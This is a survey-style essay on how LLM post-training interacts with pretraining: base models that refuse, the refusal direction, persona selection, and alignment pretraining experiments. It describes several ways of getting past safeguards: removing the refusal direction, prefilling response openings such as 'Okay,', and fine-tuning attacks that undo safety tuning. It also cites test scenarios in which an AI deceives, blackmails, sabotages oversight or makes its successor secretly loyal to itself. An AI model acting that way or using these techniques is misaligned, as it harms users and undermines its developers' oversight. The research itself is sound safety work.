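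The team also compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. Afterward, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. On this account, pretraining makes a high score reachable, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. But part of the reduction in program length may simply come from the GSM8K training examples in the post-training data, which in effect already gave the models some of what the long programs would have supplied.

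This answers Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A few examples can be enough to reach 72%, while another few points require far more information, so their rising curve is compatible with LIMA's success. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the last layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. On GSM8K, it gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods, so its failures do not show that the missing skill requires a lot of information.

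That reply is convincing about information but not about style, because a short program can change more than a model's style. For example, a 545-byte program that makes a model work through a problem step by step changes how it reaches the answer. The new definition therefore no longer includes the original claim that alignment teaches formats, only the claim that it adds little information.

The definition also leaves open how short a program must be, and how high its score must be, for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled place to draw these lines, so they plot the whole trade-off instead. Their method can support the hypothesis for a given task but cannot refute it, because it finds only upper bounds on program length. Even if the shortest known program is long, a shorter one may exist. Program length also does not reflect the effort of finding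 the program, which might include years of work on RLHF to learn what a good answer looks like. Finally, the definition needs a scoring rule, which exists for school mathematics but not for whether a model is honest with its users in general.

### What a sufficient method leaves unmeasured

If a light method reaches a certain score, it is sufficient for that score, but the result doesn't show how removing RLHF would affect the other behaviour a developer cares about. Suppose RLHF improves 100 kinds of behaviour, and a prompt reproduces the 60 improvements that a chat benchmark tests. The two models will get the same score, but a developer who replaces RLHF with the prompt will lose the other 40 improvements.

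Even on the benchmarks where the light methods do well, post-training does not look dispensable. On Lin's ratings, the URIAL prompt raised Llama 2 7B by 1.43 points, and Meta's SFT and RLHF raised it by 1.57. Each gain is large on its own, as one would expect if the two methods are redundant with each other. To confirm this, the team would have had to give the prompt to the chat model too. If the chat model gained little from it, most of the two effects would overlap. The prompt also imitates models trained with RLHF, so removing RLHF from the whole field would have removed much of the prompt's content.

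Vergara-Browne's results come closer to measuring the effect of removing post-training, because the team adapted checkpoints from both before and after post-training as well as they could. With Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, their best GSM8K score was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the best scores were 49.6% and 70.5%. Both scores were therefore more than 20 points lower without post-training, even though the mathematics score before post-training levelled off only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, which is not light tuning. These differences reflect post-training as a whole, not RLHF alone, and they may be somewhat inflated because SmolLM3's post-training included training data for both tests.

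## Has the base model already seen what post-training teaches?

The comparisons in the previous section rely on base models to show how a language model behaves without post-training. But many recent base models have already trained on chatbot answers, on instructions paired with responses, or on text that developers had filtered to remove unsafe material. If such a model does almost as well without post-training, pretraining may already have taught the behaviour, which would make post-training redundant rather than dispensable.

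### How assistant behaviour gets into pretraining data

People have posted many chatbot answers online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most pretraining text comes from the web. Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and runs to the end of 2024. Ettinger and colleagues used about 3.15 billion of these pages. If only one in 100,000 contained a chatbot's refusal, the model would have trained on about 31,500 refusals before post-training began. For comparison, SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 110,000 safety prompts.

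The team's quality filter may have raised the share of such text. A small classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled a set of good examples, which included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. The highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the training data. A page that read like a ChatGPT answer was therefore more likely to be included, whether a person or a model wrote it.

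Detector errors make it hard to measure how much of the web now comes from AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses 71 Common Crawl releases from January 2019 to August 2026. The releases from before ChatGPT contain almost no chatbot text, so the share of text a detector flags in them is an estimate of its false positive rate.

Developers also add assistant text on purpose. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of its first Qwen models, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). It did the same for Qwen2, and also used earlier Qwen models to filter pretraining text and write some of it (Yang, Yang and colleagues, *Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using post-trained Qwen2 models to write part of the pretraining data and a reward model to help choose what to keep. Human preferences that shaped one generation's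 post-training could therefore influence the next generation's base model. This supports what Bhaskar and colleagues suspect, that their Qwen2.5 model without SFT had already received similar training.

Olmo 3's developers kept instruction data out of the main pretraining stage and added it only in midtraining. About 1.1% of the midtraining tokens came from Tülu 3's SFT data, 5.0% from Flan, an older collection of language tasks written as instructions, and 8.3% from reasoning that other models wrote. The Tülu 3 portion alone contained about 1.45 million documents, far more than InstructGPT's entire SFT stage used. Other developers add instruction data during main pretraining. *K2-V2* (2025), for example, includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that an instruction-tuned Mistral model wrote from existing documents.

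Removing text from a base model's training data can also change its behaviour. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google used rules and trained classifiers to remove harmful content from the data for its first Gemma models, and *Gemma 2* (2024) reports using the same techniques. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the filtering was meant to make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model less likely to produce harmful content.

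Filtering can make refusals a larger share of a corpus without adding any. Suppose a corpus contains 100 conversations in which someone asks for something dangerous, and the other person helps in 80 and refuses in 20. If a filter removes 60 of the conversations with help, 20 of each kind remain. A model that learned these proportions would refuse half the time instead of a fifth.

Many developers combine filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then separately training a copy of the pretrained model on safety data with SFT and reinforcement learning. That copy served as one of two teachers for the final model. Removing the safety teacher would leave the filter's effects in place.

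### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested whether models learn to refuse harmful requests only in post-training, as many researchers had assumed. They gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models (Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and to its chat version, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

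The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the content of the request. Removing post-training therefore lowered the refusal rate by 42 percentage points, less than the 90 that a test of the chat models alone might have suggested.

That figure is a rough estimate. Kissane and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a base model writes, and their count misses refusals that begin in other ways. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates between 15% and 48% in the base models it tested.

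The prompts also had to differ between models. Qwen's base model handled the special markers that format conversations for its chat version, which suggests that its pretraining data contained similarly formatted text. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the team changed the markers slightly.

### The refusal direction

Base and chat models could refuse at similar rates for quite different reasons. To compare their mechanisms, Kissane and colleagues used a method from Arditi and colleagues, who had traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in the network's internal state. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The refusal direction is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

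$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The team used 32 requests of each kind. To suppress refusals, they removed the part of each vector $x$ that lies along this direction. To cause refusals, they added a multiple of the direction:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r \qquad\qquad x_{\text{added}} = x + \alpha\, r$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Removal changes only the part of $x$ along $\hat r$. If the vectors had only two numbers, with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, removal would give $(0, 4)$.

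In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding the direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also caused refusals of harmless ones. Removing it almost eliminated refusals. Adding the direction worked whether it was measured in the base model or the chat model.

This transfer is the most informative result because a signal measured in the chat model caused refusals in a base model with no chat training. The base model must therefore already have contained the mechanism that turns the signal into a refusal, and chat training appears to have strengthened this mechanism rather than created it. The experiment cannot show where the mechanism came from, but both developers trained these models after ChatGPT's release, so the pretraining data may have included chatbot refusals.

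### A control from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 is a natural control because all of its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT's answers in the training data cannot be the only source of refusals in base models.

The refusals differed in style, though. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse in a short, blunt sentence, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations, probably because it was trained on ChatGPT's responses. But many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models already sounded like a chat model's.

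The mechanism seems to have differed as well. Adding the direction measured in LLaMA 1 often caused what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Removing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction worked, but removing the one from LLaMA 1 did not.

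One explanation is that Qwen and Gemma had already learned ChatGPT's way of refusing from their pretraining data and chat training only made it more frequent, whereas LLaMA 1 had to learn it during chat training. Kissane and colleagues consider this possible but say they have not shown it. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and the three models differ in size, developer and pretraining methods. With only one control, any of these differences could be responsible.

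Pythia 12B, an open model trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up test posted in the comments under the post. But when the prompt began with Vicuna's standard one-paragraph introduction, which describes a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused 100%. Many of these refusals were incompetent, but the introduction still raised the refusal rate by 87 points, more than twice the average gap between the base and chat models. Kissane and colleagues had left it out of their LLaMA 1 tests because they worried that it would show the model how to behave.

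### Two ways to begin with "Okay"

An even smaller change can have a large effect if it comes at the start of the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, treated a response as an opening $c$ followed by a continuation $y$. The probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$ is then

$$p(c, y\mid x) = p(c\mid x)\; p(y\mid x, c).$$

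A model may continue very well from an opening it rarely generates. To test for this, the team supplied the first two tokens of each response and had the model generate the rest.

In the first test, on mathematics, the Olmo 3 7B base model solved 42% of MATH-500 problems on its own, but 78% when each response began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT solved 75%. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of starting this way from 0.14 to 0.65. After the opening, the base and trained models mostly made similar predictions when given the same text. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from making a good opening more likely.

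The ordinary word "Okay" has this effect because it opens 83% of the model-written reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues confirmed the link by replacing the word in the data and retraining the model.

They then gave the base model 200 unsafe requests. With the opening that had helped in mathematics, it produced harmful responses 0.2% of the time. When the response began with a space, "Okay" and a comma, the rate was 42.4%. The two openings differ only in spacing and punctuation. In one example, the model first reasoned about the request and called it "a serious and illegal question" when the opening had the blank line, but gave the instructions immediately when it had the comma.

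It is unclear why the two openings lead to such different responses. Both moved the model's internal state closer to the states produced by reasoning text, so that measure does not distinguish them. The blank line may explain the difference. Olmo 3's developers separated messages in their midtraining instruction data with blank lines, so "Okay" after a blank line could resemble the start of a considered answer, while "Okay," on the same line could resemble somebody agreeing to a request.

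In any case, the same weights produced both behaviours. A base model's average rate of harmful responses depends partly on how often it produces each opening. Post-training could lower that rate a great deal by changing the first few tokens, without teaching the model anything new about which requests are dangerous. This would still matter, because a model that can refuse but often doesn't is not safe to release.

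When the response began with "I'm sorry", Olmo also refused harmless requests, such as how to stop a Python process, so a better opening does not always help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The results may also depend heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues ran the safety test only on Olmo, and found no opening that helped Llama 3.1 8B with mathematics. Olmo's midtraining data pairs "Okay" with reasoning so often that openings may have an unusually strong effect on it.

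### Selecting a character

Many of these results fit the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a language model learned to write in pretraining. We can write this in much the same way as the effect of an opening. If $k$ is the character who responds, then

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_k p(k\mid x)\; p(y\mid x, k).$$

Suppose that a base model presented with a harmful request might continue as any of three characters, and post-training changes only how likely each one is:

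| Character | How often it refuses | Probability before post-training | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious assistant | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Forum poster | 5% | 30% | 3% |
| Villain's henchman | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| **Overall refusal rate** | | **49%** | **90%** |

The overall rates are close to the averages that Kissane and colleagues found, although no character has changed its behaviour. The account may also explain why a model might refuse without having read any chatbot text. Ordinary writing includes human assistants who turn down improper requests, so labelling the next speaker "Assistant" could be enough to bring out such a character. Vicuna's introduction makes the label much more explicit, which would explain its effect on Pythia.

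But training that taught one character to refuse more often could produce the same overall rates, so evidence from models' internal states is more useful. Marks and colleagues cite research that found an "Assistant axis" in those of chat models. The assistant is at one end, along with helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model towards the other end can make it stop describing itself as an AI. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the assistant.

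Assistants also sometimes show traits that nobody would have trained into them. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. They think post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal, and conclude that the model took it from AI characters in its pretraining text.

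Some recent base models can imitate particular assistants. In informal tests, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was asked how to make quick money and gave a formatted list of side jobs with a warning about scams. When the prompt looked like code for calling Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model was asked for its one wish, it said that an AI language model has no personal wishes. Both examples are the best of several attempts, so they show that the base model can write like an assistant but not how often it does.

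LLaMA 1 fits the account less well, because its refusal directions and Vicuna's were less interchangeable than they should have been if chat training had only selected an existing character. Marks and colleagues allow for refinement as well as selection, so this result doesn't contradict their account, but allowing more refinement makes the account harder to test. They also point out that the internal evidence may be biased, because researchers may recognise concepts a model learned in pretraining more easily than those it learned later. This would make post-training look more like selection than it is.

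### Assistants built from old books

The meaning of "removing post-training" therefore depends on the base model. For Olmo 3, it means skipping SFT and everything after it, but keeping about 14 billion midtraining tokens of instructions and reasoning. Comparing such a base model with its chat version measures only the removal effect of post-training, because the pretraining data still contains assistant text. Measuring the solo effect requires a base model trained without any assistant text.

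A few teams have come close by training only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. Both teams then turned their models into assistants.

Luo and colleagues asked both models about historical events from before their cutoff dates. They counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and added accurate information beyond what was in the question:

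| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 0.9% | 6.2% |

These solo effects are large relative to where the models started. The base models presumably had more knowledge than their answers showed, and post-training made them better at answering questions. Talkie may also have learned some facts during post-training, because the last stage used its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

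Talkie's post-training reintroduced modern habits. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then used DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier, smaller version came out of this training "speaking in listicles". Although the developers had kept chatbot text out of the pretraining data, a chatbot's preferences still reached the model through the judge.

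TypewriterLM is a stricter test. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 examples whose answers used only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions. They compared this version with GPT-1900, another historical model, whose developer had tuned it on answers that modern models wrote freely. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons on 376 requests that a person of the period could have answered. Modern answers therefore gave GPT-1900 only a small advantage, although it has less than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM. This version of TypewriterLM did significantly worse than talkie on precise instructions.

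A model can therefore become a basic assistant with little or no chatbot text in its pretraining data. The amount may not be zero, because some later text got past both teams' filters. Talkie, for example, learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. The main results for both models cover knowledge and instruction-following, so they do not show whether such a model would learn to refuse as readily as a modern one.

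Levine and colleagues already have most of what such a test would need. They trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Giving both models identical post-training and measuring refusals before and after would produce all four scores. A difference in the solo and removal effects would suggest that something in modern text overlaps with post-training. Attributing the overlap to chatbots would require another twin trained on web text from just before November 2022, because text from 1930 differs from today's in many ways besides the absence of ChatGPT.

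## What happens when the pretraining data is changed as well?

Most of the experiments so far changed only post-training, so they could not show whether its effects overlap with those of pretraining. Testing for this overlap requires two base models, one pretrained with the text suspected of causing it and one without, each scored before and after identical post-training.

Few teams have changed the pretraining data as well, because each extra base model needs its own pretraining run. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) puts the cost of each of its models at about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. Those models have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Other teams save money by changing only the midtraining data.

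### Four corpora and one post-training recipe

Tice and colleagues suspected that AI models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained four base models on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for one, and for another the same text after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of it, including nearly all discussion of AI. For the other two, they used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots, described an AI that faced a high-stakes decision and chose either a misaligned action (one that serves its own goals against its developers' wishes) or an aligned one.

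The test had 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The team drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about the situation in each one. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

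All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, following the Olmo 3 recipe. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the article questions. The base models' prompts began by telling them they were AIs, so the closest comparison after post-training is the result with the plain prompt "You are an AI assistant". The last column adds the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" to that prompt.

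| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training, plain prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

We can treat each change to the pretraining data as an ingredient, with its solo effect measured in the base model and its removal effect measured after post-training. Effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more aligned choices.

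| Change to the pretraining data | Solo effect | Removal effect, plain prompt | Interaction | Removal effect, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 13.8 | 9.6 | −4.2 | 5.8 | −8.0 |
| Misaligned documents | −6.1 | 14.2 | +20.3 | 12.6 | +18.7 |
| Aligned documents | 35.5 | 28.6 | −6.9 | 24.2 | −11.3 |

The effect of the aligned documents overlaps a little with that of post-training, but most of it remains after post-training. Part of the negative interaction could come from measuring in percentage points, because a model that chooses wrongly only 9% of the time has little room to improve. But the interaction is also negative in ratios, since the aligned documents cut misaligned choices by a factor of 4.9 in the base model and by 3.3 or 3.6 after post-training, depending on the prompt.

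The misaligned documents made the base model worse but improved the model that came out of post-training. Because the effect changes sign, no rescaling of the scores could remove the interaction. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read many examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. But the reversal appeared only when the documents were included throughout pretraining. When the team added them in midtraining or at the very end, the base models chose the misaligned option 67% and 74% of the time, and after post-training both still chose it more often than the model trained on ordinary text. The reversal may also be due to chance, since each mixture had only one training run.

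### Post-training aimed at other harms

When the pretraining data was ordinary web text, post-training lowered misaligned choices by 3.7 points with the plain prompt and 11.2 with the longer one, so about two thirds of the larger reduction came from adding three adjectives to the prompt. By this measure, post-training was close to dispensable, and its effect alone was too small to overlap much with that of another ingredient.

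Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety data in post-training dealt with other problems. It came from three public datasets about toxic content and users who ask for dangerous help, whereas the questions were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The experiment therefore shows that the aligned documents had an effect that this post-training did not. It leaves open whether post-training aimed at the same behaviour would have made those documents redundant. On personality tests for traits such as narcissism, post-training did remove most of the differences between the models.

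Results from two comparison models suggest that the aligned documents are replaceable. With the plain prompt, the post-trained Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned option 13.6% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 13.0%, close to the 12.4% for the model trained on aligned documents. Neither comparison model was trained on the team's synthetic documents. Both had far more pretraining, and post-training that included reinforcement learning, so we can't tell what replaced the documents.

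The questions are also a limitation. A model can pick the aligned option from a list of two without behaving that way when it writes freely or uses tools. For the article questions, the aligned documents came close to teaching the answers. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the aligned documents lowered misaligned choices on them from 40% to 6% in the base models, and from 31% to 7% after post-training with the longer prompt. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, on similar topics and in the same format. When Tice and colleagues used long stories featuring a virtuous AI character, the base models improved much less. They suggest that these stories contained less information about AI behaviour, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could not apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

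### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a much stronger model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. One trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

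On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the aligned version did best and the misaligned version worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. On seven chat tests, which covered topics such as deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, the aligned and misaligned versions mostly scored about the same, though the misaligned version did better on one test and the aligned version on another. The three versions had about the same average score on agentic tests, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

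The documents and the reinforcement learning could be redundant with each other. Scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, which gives this some support. But the researchers would have to compare the versions on the same chat tests before the reasoning training to find out whether the documents had a large effect on their own.

Later training might instead have overwritten what the models learned from the documents. It cannot have erased everything, because the differences on the multiple-choice questions remained after the same reinforcement learning.

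A failure to generalise fits the results best. The effect shrinks steadily as the tests become less like the documents, starting with the textbook questions. The chat results also suggest that the models learned little from how the AI in the documents behaved. One midtrained version was trained on documents about good behaviour and the other on documents about bad behaviour, yet both scored at least as well as the version without the documents on every chat test, and much better on two. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures in any form may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

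None of the three versions had any safety training. The researchers sensibly left it out so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents, but this means the experiment cannot show whether ordinary safety training makes alignment midtraining unnecessary. The experiment also tested only one set of documents, which the researchers say may have been too small.

### Rules for a shipping company

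A more artificial experiment separates redundancy from overwriting much better. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. The model can take the cheapest ship or follow a seven-rule Charter that often points to a more expensive one. Because the Charter is fictional, no model could have learned it in ordinary pretraining.

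The team trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. In midtraining, one version saw 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and the other saw as many about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction tuning, both were fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of the dispatching job in which following the Charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the first version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples fit either motive, this difference came from the midtraining documents.

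When the fine-tuning examples showed dispatchers following the Charter where it conflicted with profit, midtraining on the Charter became redundant for the rules in those examples. A control model that had never read about the Charter followed those rules as fully as the model that had. For two rules that appeared only in midtraining, the Charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%, and in the smaller Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. Much of that gain depended on documents that showed somebody following the two rules, and it shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with descriptions of the same length.

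Very little fine-tuning data was needed to overwrite the behaviour learned in midtraining. The team changed 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) to favour the motive opposed to midtraining. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one version of the model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The first version could still recite the Charter and, in conversation, still claimed to prefer following rules to making money, so the fine-tuning had changed its behaviour on the job without erasing what it had learned.

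The method of post-training also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, midtraining on the Charter raised Charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same task. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheaper ship. OpenAI's models might likewise have retained what they learned from the documents without acting on it in chat, but nobody has checked.

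### Redundancy that appears only under stress

Refusing harmful requests is a better place to look for overlap with pretraining, because nearly all post-training tries to teach it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages as explanations of why the content was harmful, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which somebody refuses a request, and added moral lessons. They also put a warning tag into unsafe text. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded:

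| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | near 0% | near 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Safety pretraining has a solo effect of 33 points and a removal effect of about zero after safety tuning, which makes it a clear example of redundancy. Testing only the finished models would have shown no benefit from changing the pretraining data. But a little further training on mathematics problems undid most of the safety tuning, and almost all of the benefit of safety pretraining reappeared.

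The comparison is imperfect because Maini and colleagues tested the base models with unfinished text and the tuned models with requests, so the first two rows are not quite on the same scale. They also added examples with the warning tag to the safety tuning of the models that had seen the tag in pretraining. Without the tag, the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons still lowered the last figure substantially, from 38.8% to 20.0%. Only deleting unsafe text raised it to 43.8%. In Tice's experiment, too, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

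Deleting the obvious text from pretraining data can fail to remove an ingredient, because a model may work out the missing content from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* with a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that answered which drug causes a given harm, but kept statements about what each drug does. After safety tuning, the model refused direct requests for harmful drugs. But when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it gave the harmful information up to 31% of the time, apparently because it had learned to reverse the facts it had read.

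Li and colleagues' own method inserts a short verdict, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and again in the SFT responses. They compared it with a version that had verdicts only in SFT. Both models remained safe after further training on harmless data. When an attacker fine-tuned them on harmful examples, the model with verdicts only in SFT soon stopped producing verdicts, while the other mostly continued. These results show the effect of removing the pretraining verdicts, but we can't calculate the interaction between pretraining and SFT verdicts without a version that had them only in pretraining.

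The protection also depended on the developer keeping some control. In attack tests, Li and colleagues mixed a few of the original SFT examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin its answer with a verdict. After the attack, harmful requests succeeded 7.0% of the time with these two measures and 79.5% without them.

### Values that need matching post-training

Pretraining and post-training can also be complementary. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution for an AI assistant and had a model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents in that assistant's voice. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One version's data included the comments throughout pretraining, another's included them only near the end, and others' did not include them at all. All versions then received the same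 SFT, in which the assistant answered requests with the voice and values used in the comments.

On moral dilemmas that neither stage had covered, the version with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the version without them. Adding the comments only near the end brought no such gain, although both versions had trained on the same comments. Adding them near the end worked at least as well as adding them throughout for resistance to jailbreaks.

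The gain on the dilemmas depended on the SFT data. When Minder and colleagues kept the same requests but used the ordinary answers from the source datasets, the version with comments lost its advantage. The interaction is therefore positive, because the comments improved the model's choices only when SFT connected the assistant to the character in the comments. This experiment replaced one kind of SFT with another rather than removing it. Even so, a team that tried the comments only with ordinary SFT would have concluded that they had no effect.

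The same result could explain part of OpenAI's null finding. OpenAI's documents described AI systems in the third person, and nothing in its post-training on mathematics and code connected the model to the well-behaved systems. This is a guess, because Tice's post-training did not make that connection either, and the effect still survived, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply up to about 5% and only slightly after that. Choices in the dilemmas hardly changed, so more safety data of this kind could not replace the comments. However, the comments improved results on the dilemmas by only about 2 points in a smaller experiment, which used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a small pilot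 study might have led the team to drop an ingredient that mattered at the larger size.

### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Maini's model with ordinary pretraining seemed to revert to its earlier behavior after training on mathematics problems, although the problems contained nothing harmful. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this tendency is general, and they call it elasticity.

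Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A model with limited capacity does best overall by favouring the larger dataset. Let $|D_1|$ be the amount of pretraining data and $|D_2|$ the much smaller amount of alignment data, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be how much worse the model compresses each after a little training on something else. The theory predicts that

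$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a disturbance does about a thousand times as much damage to what the model learned from the alignment data as to what it learned from pretraining. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end and pulled, the softer one stretches further.

To test the prediction, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more of the safe answers started out safer, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. In other experiments, the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

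The unsafe examples make these results hard to interpret, because a model trained on unsafe answers should become less safe whether or not it tends to revert to its pretrained behavior. The theory also treats all the data as one pool, but models train on data in sequence, and the latest data often has a disproportionate influence. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens of midtraining, so the amount of data isn't the only thing that matters.

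Further training on harmless, unrelated data is a better test, and the results are mixed. Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Whatever the pretraining mixture, the rate of misaligned choices stayed near its level at the end of post-training. A return of misalignment should have been easiest to see in the model that was trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining, since post-training had improved it by 24 points with the plain prompt.

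When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models were much less stable. Their compliance with directly stated harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models with the assistant's comments throughout pretraining had no clear protection against this, although they kept their lead on the moral dilemmas. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought compliance back to about 2%. Refusals seem easier to lose than a tendency to choose one option over another, but the two experiments also differed in their models and training data.

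Values that a model learns late can also fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an already instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as good practice. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The score is the percentage of criteria that the models met on a test of reasoning about animal welfare:

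| Further training on ordinary instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2 | 51.7 |

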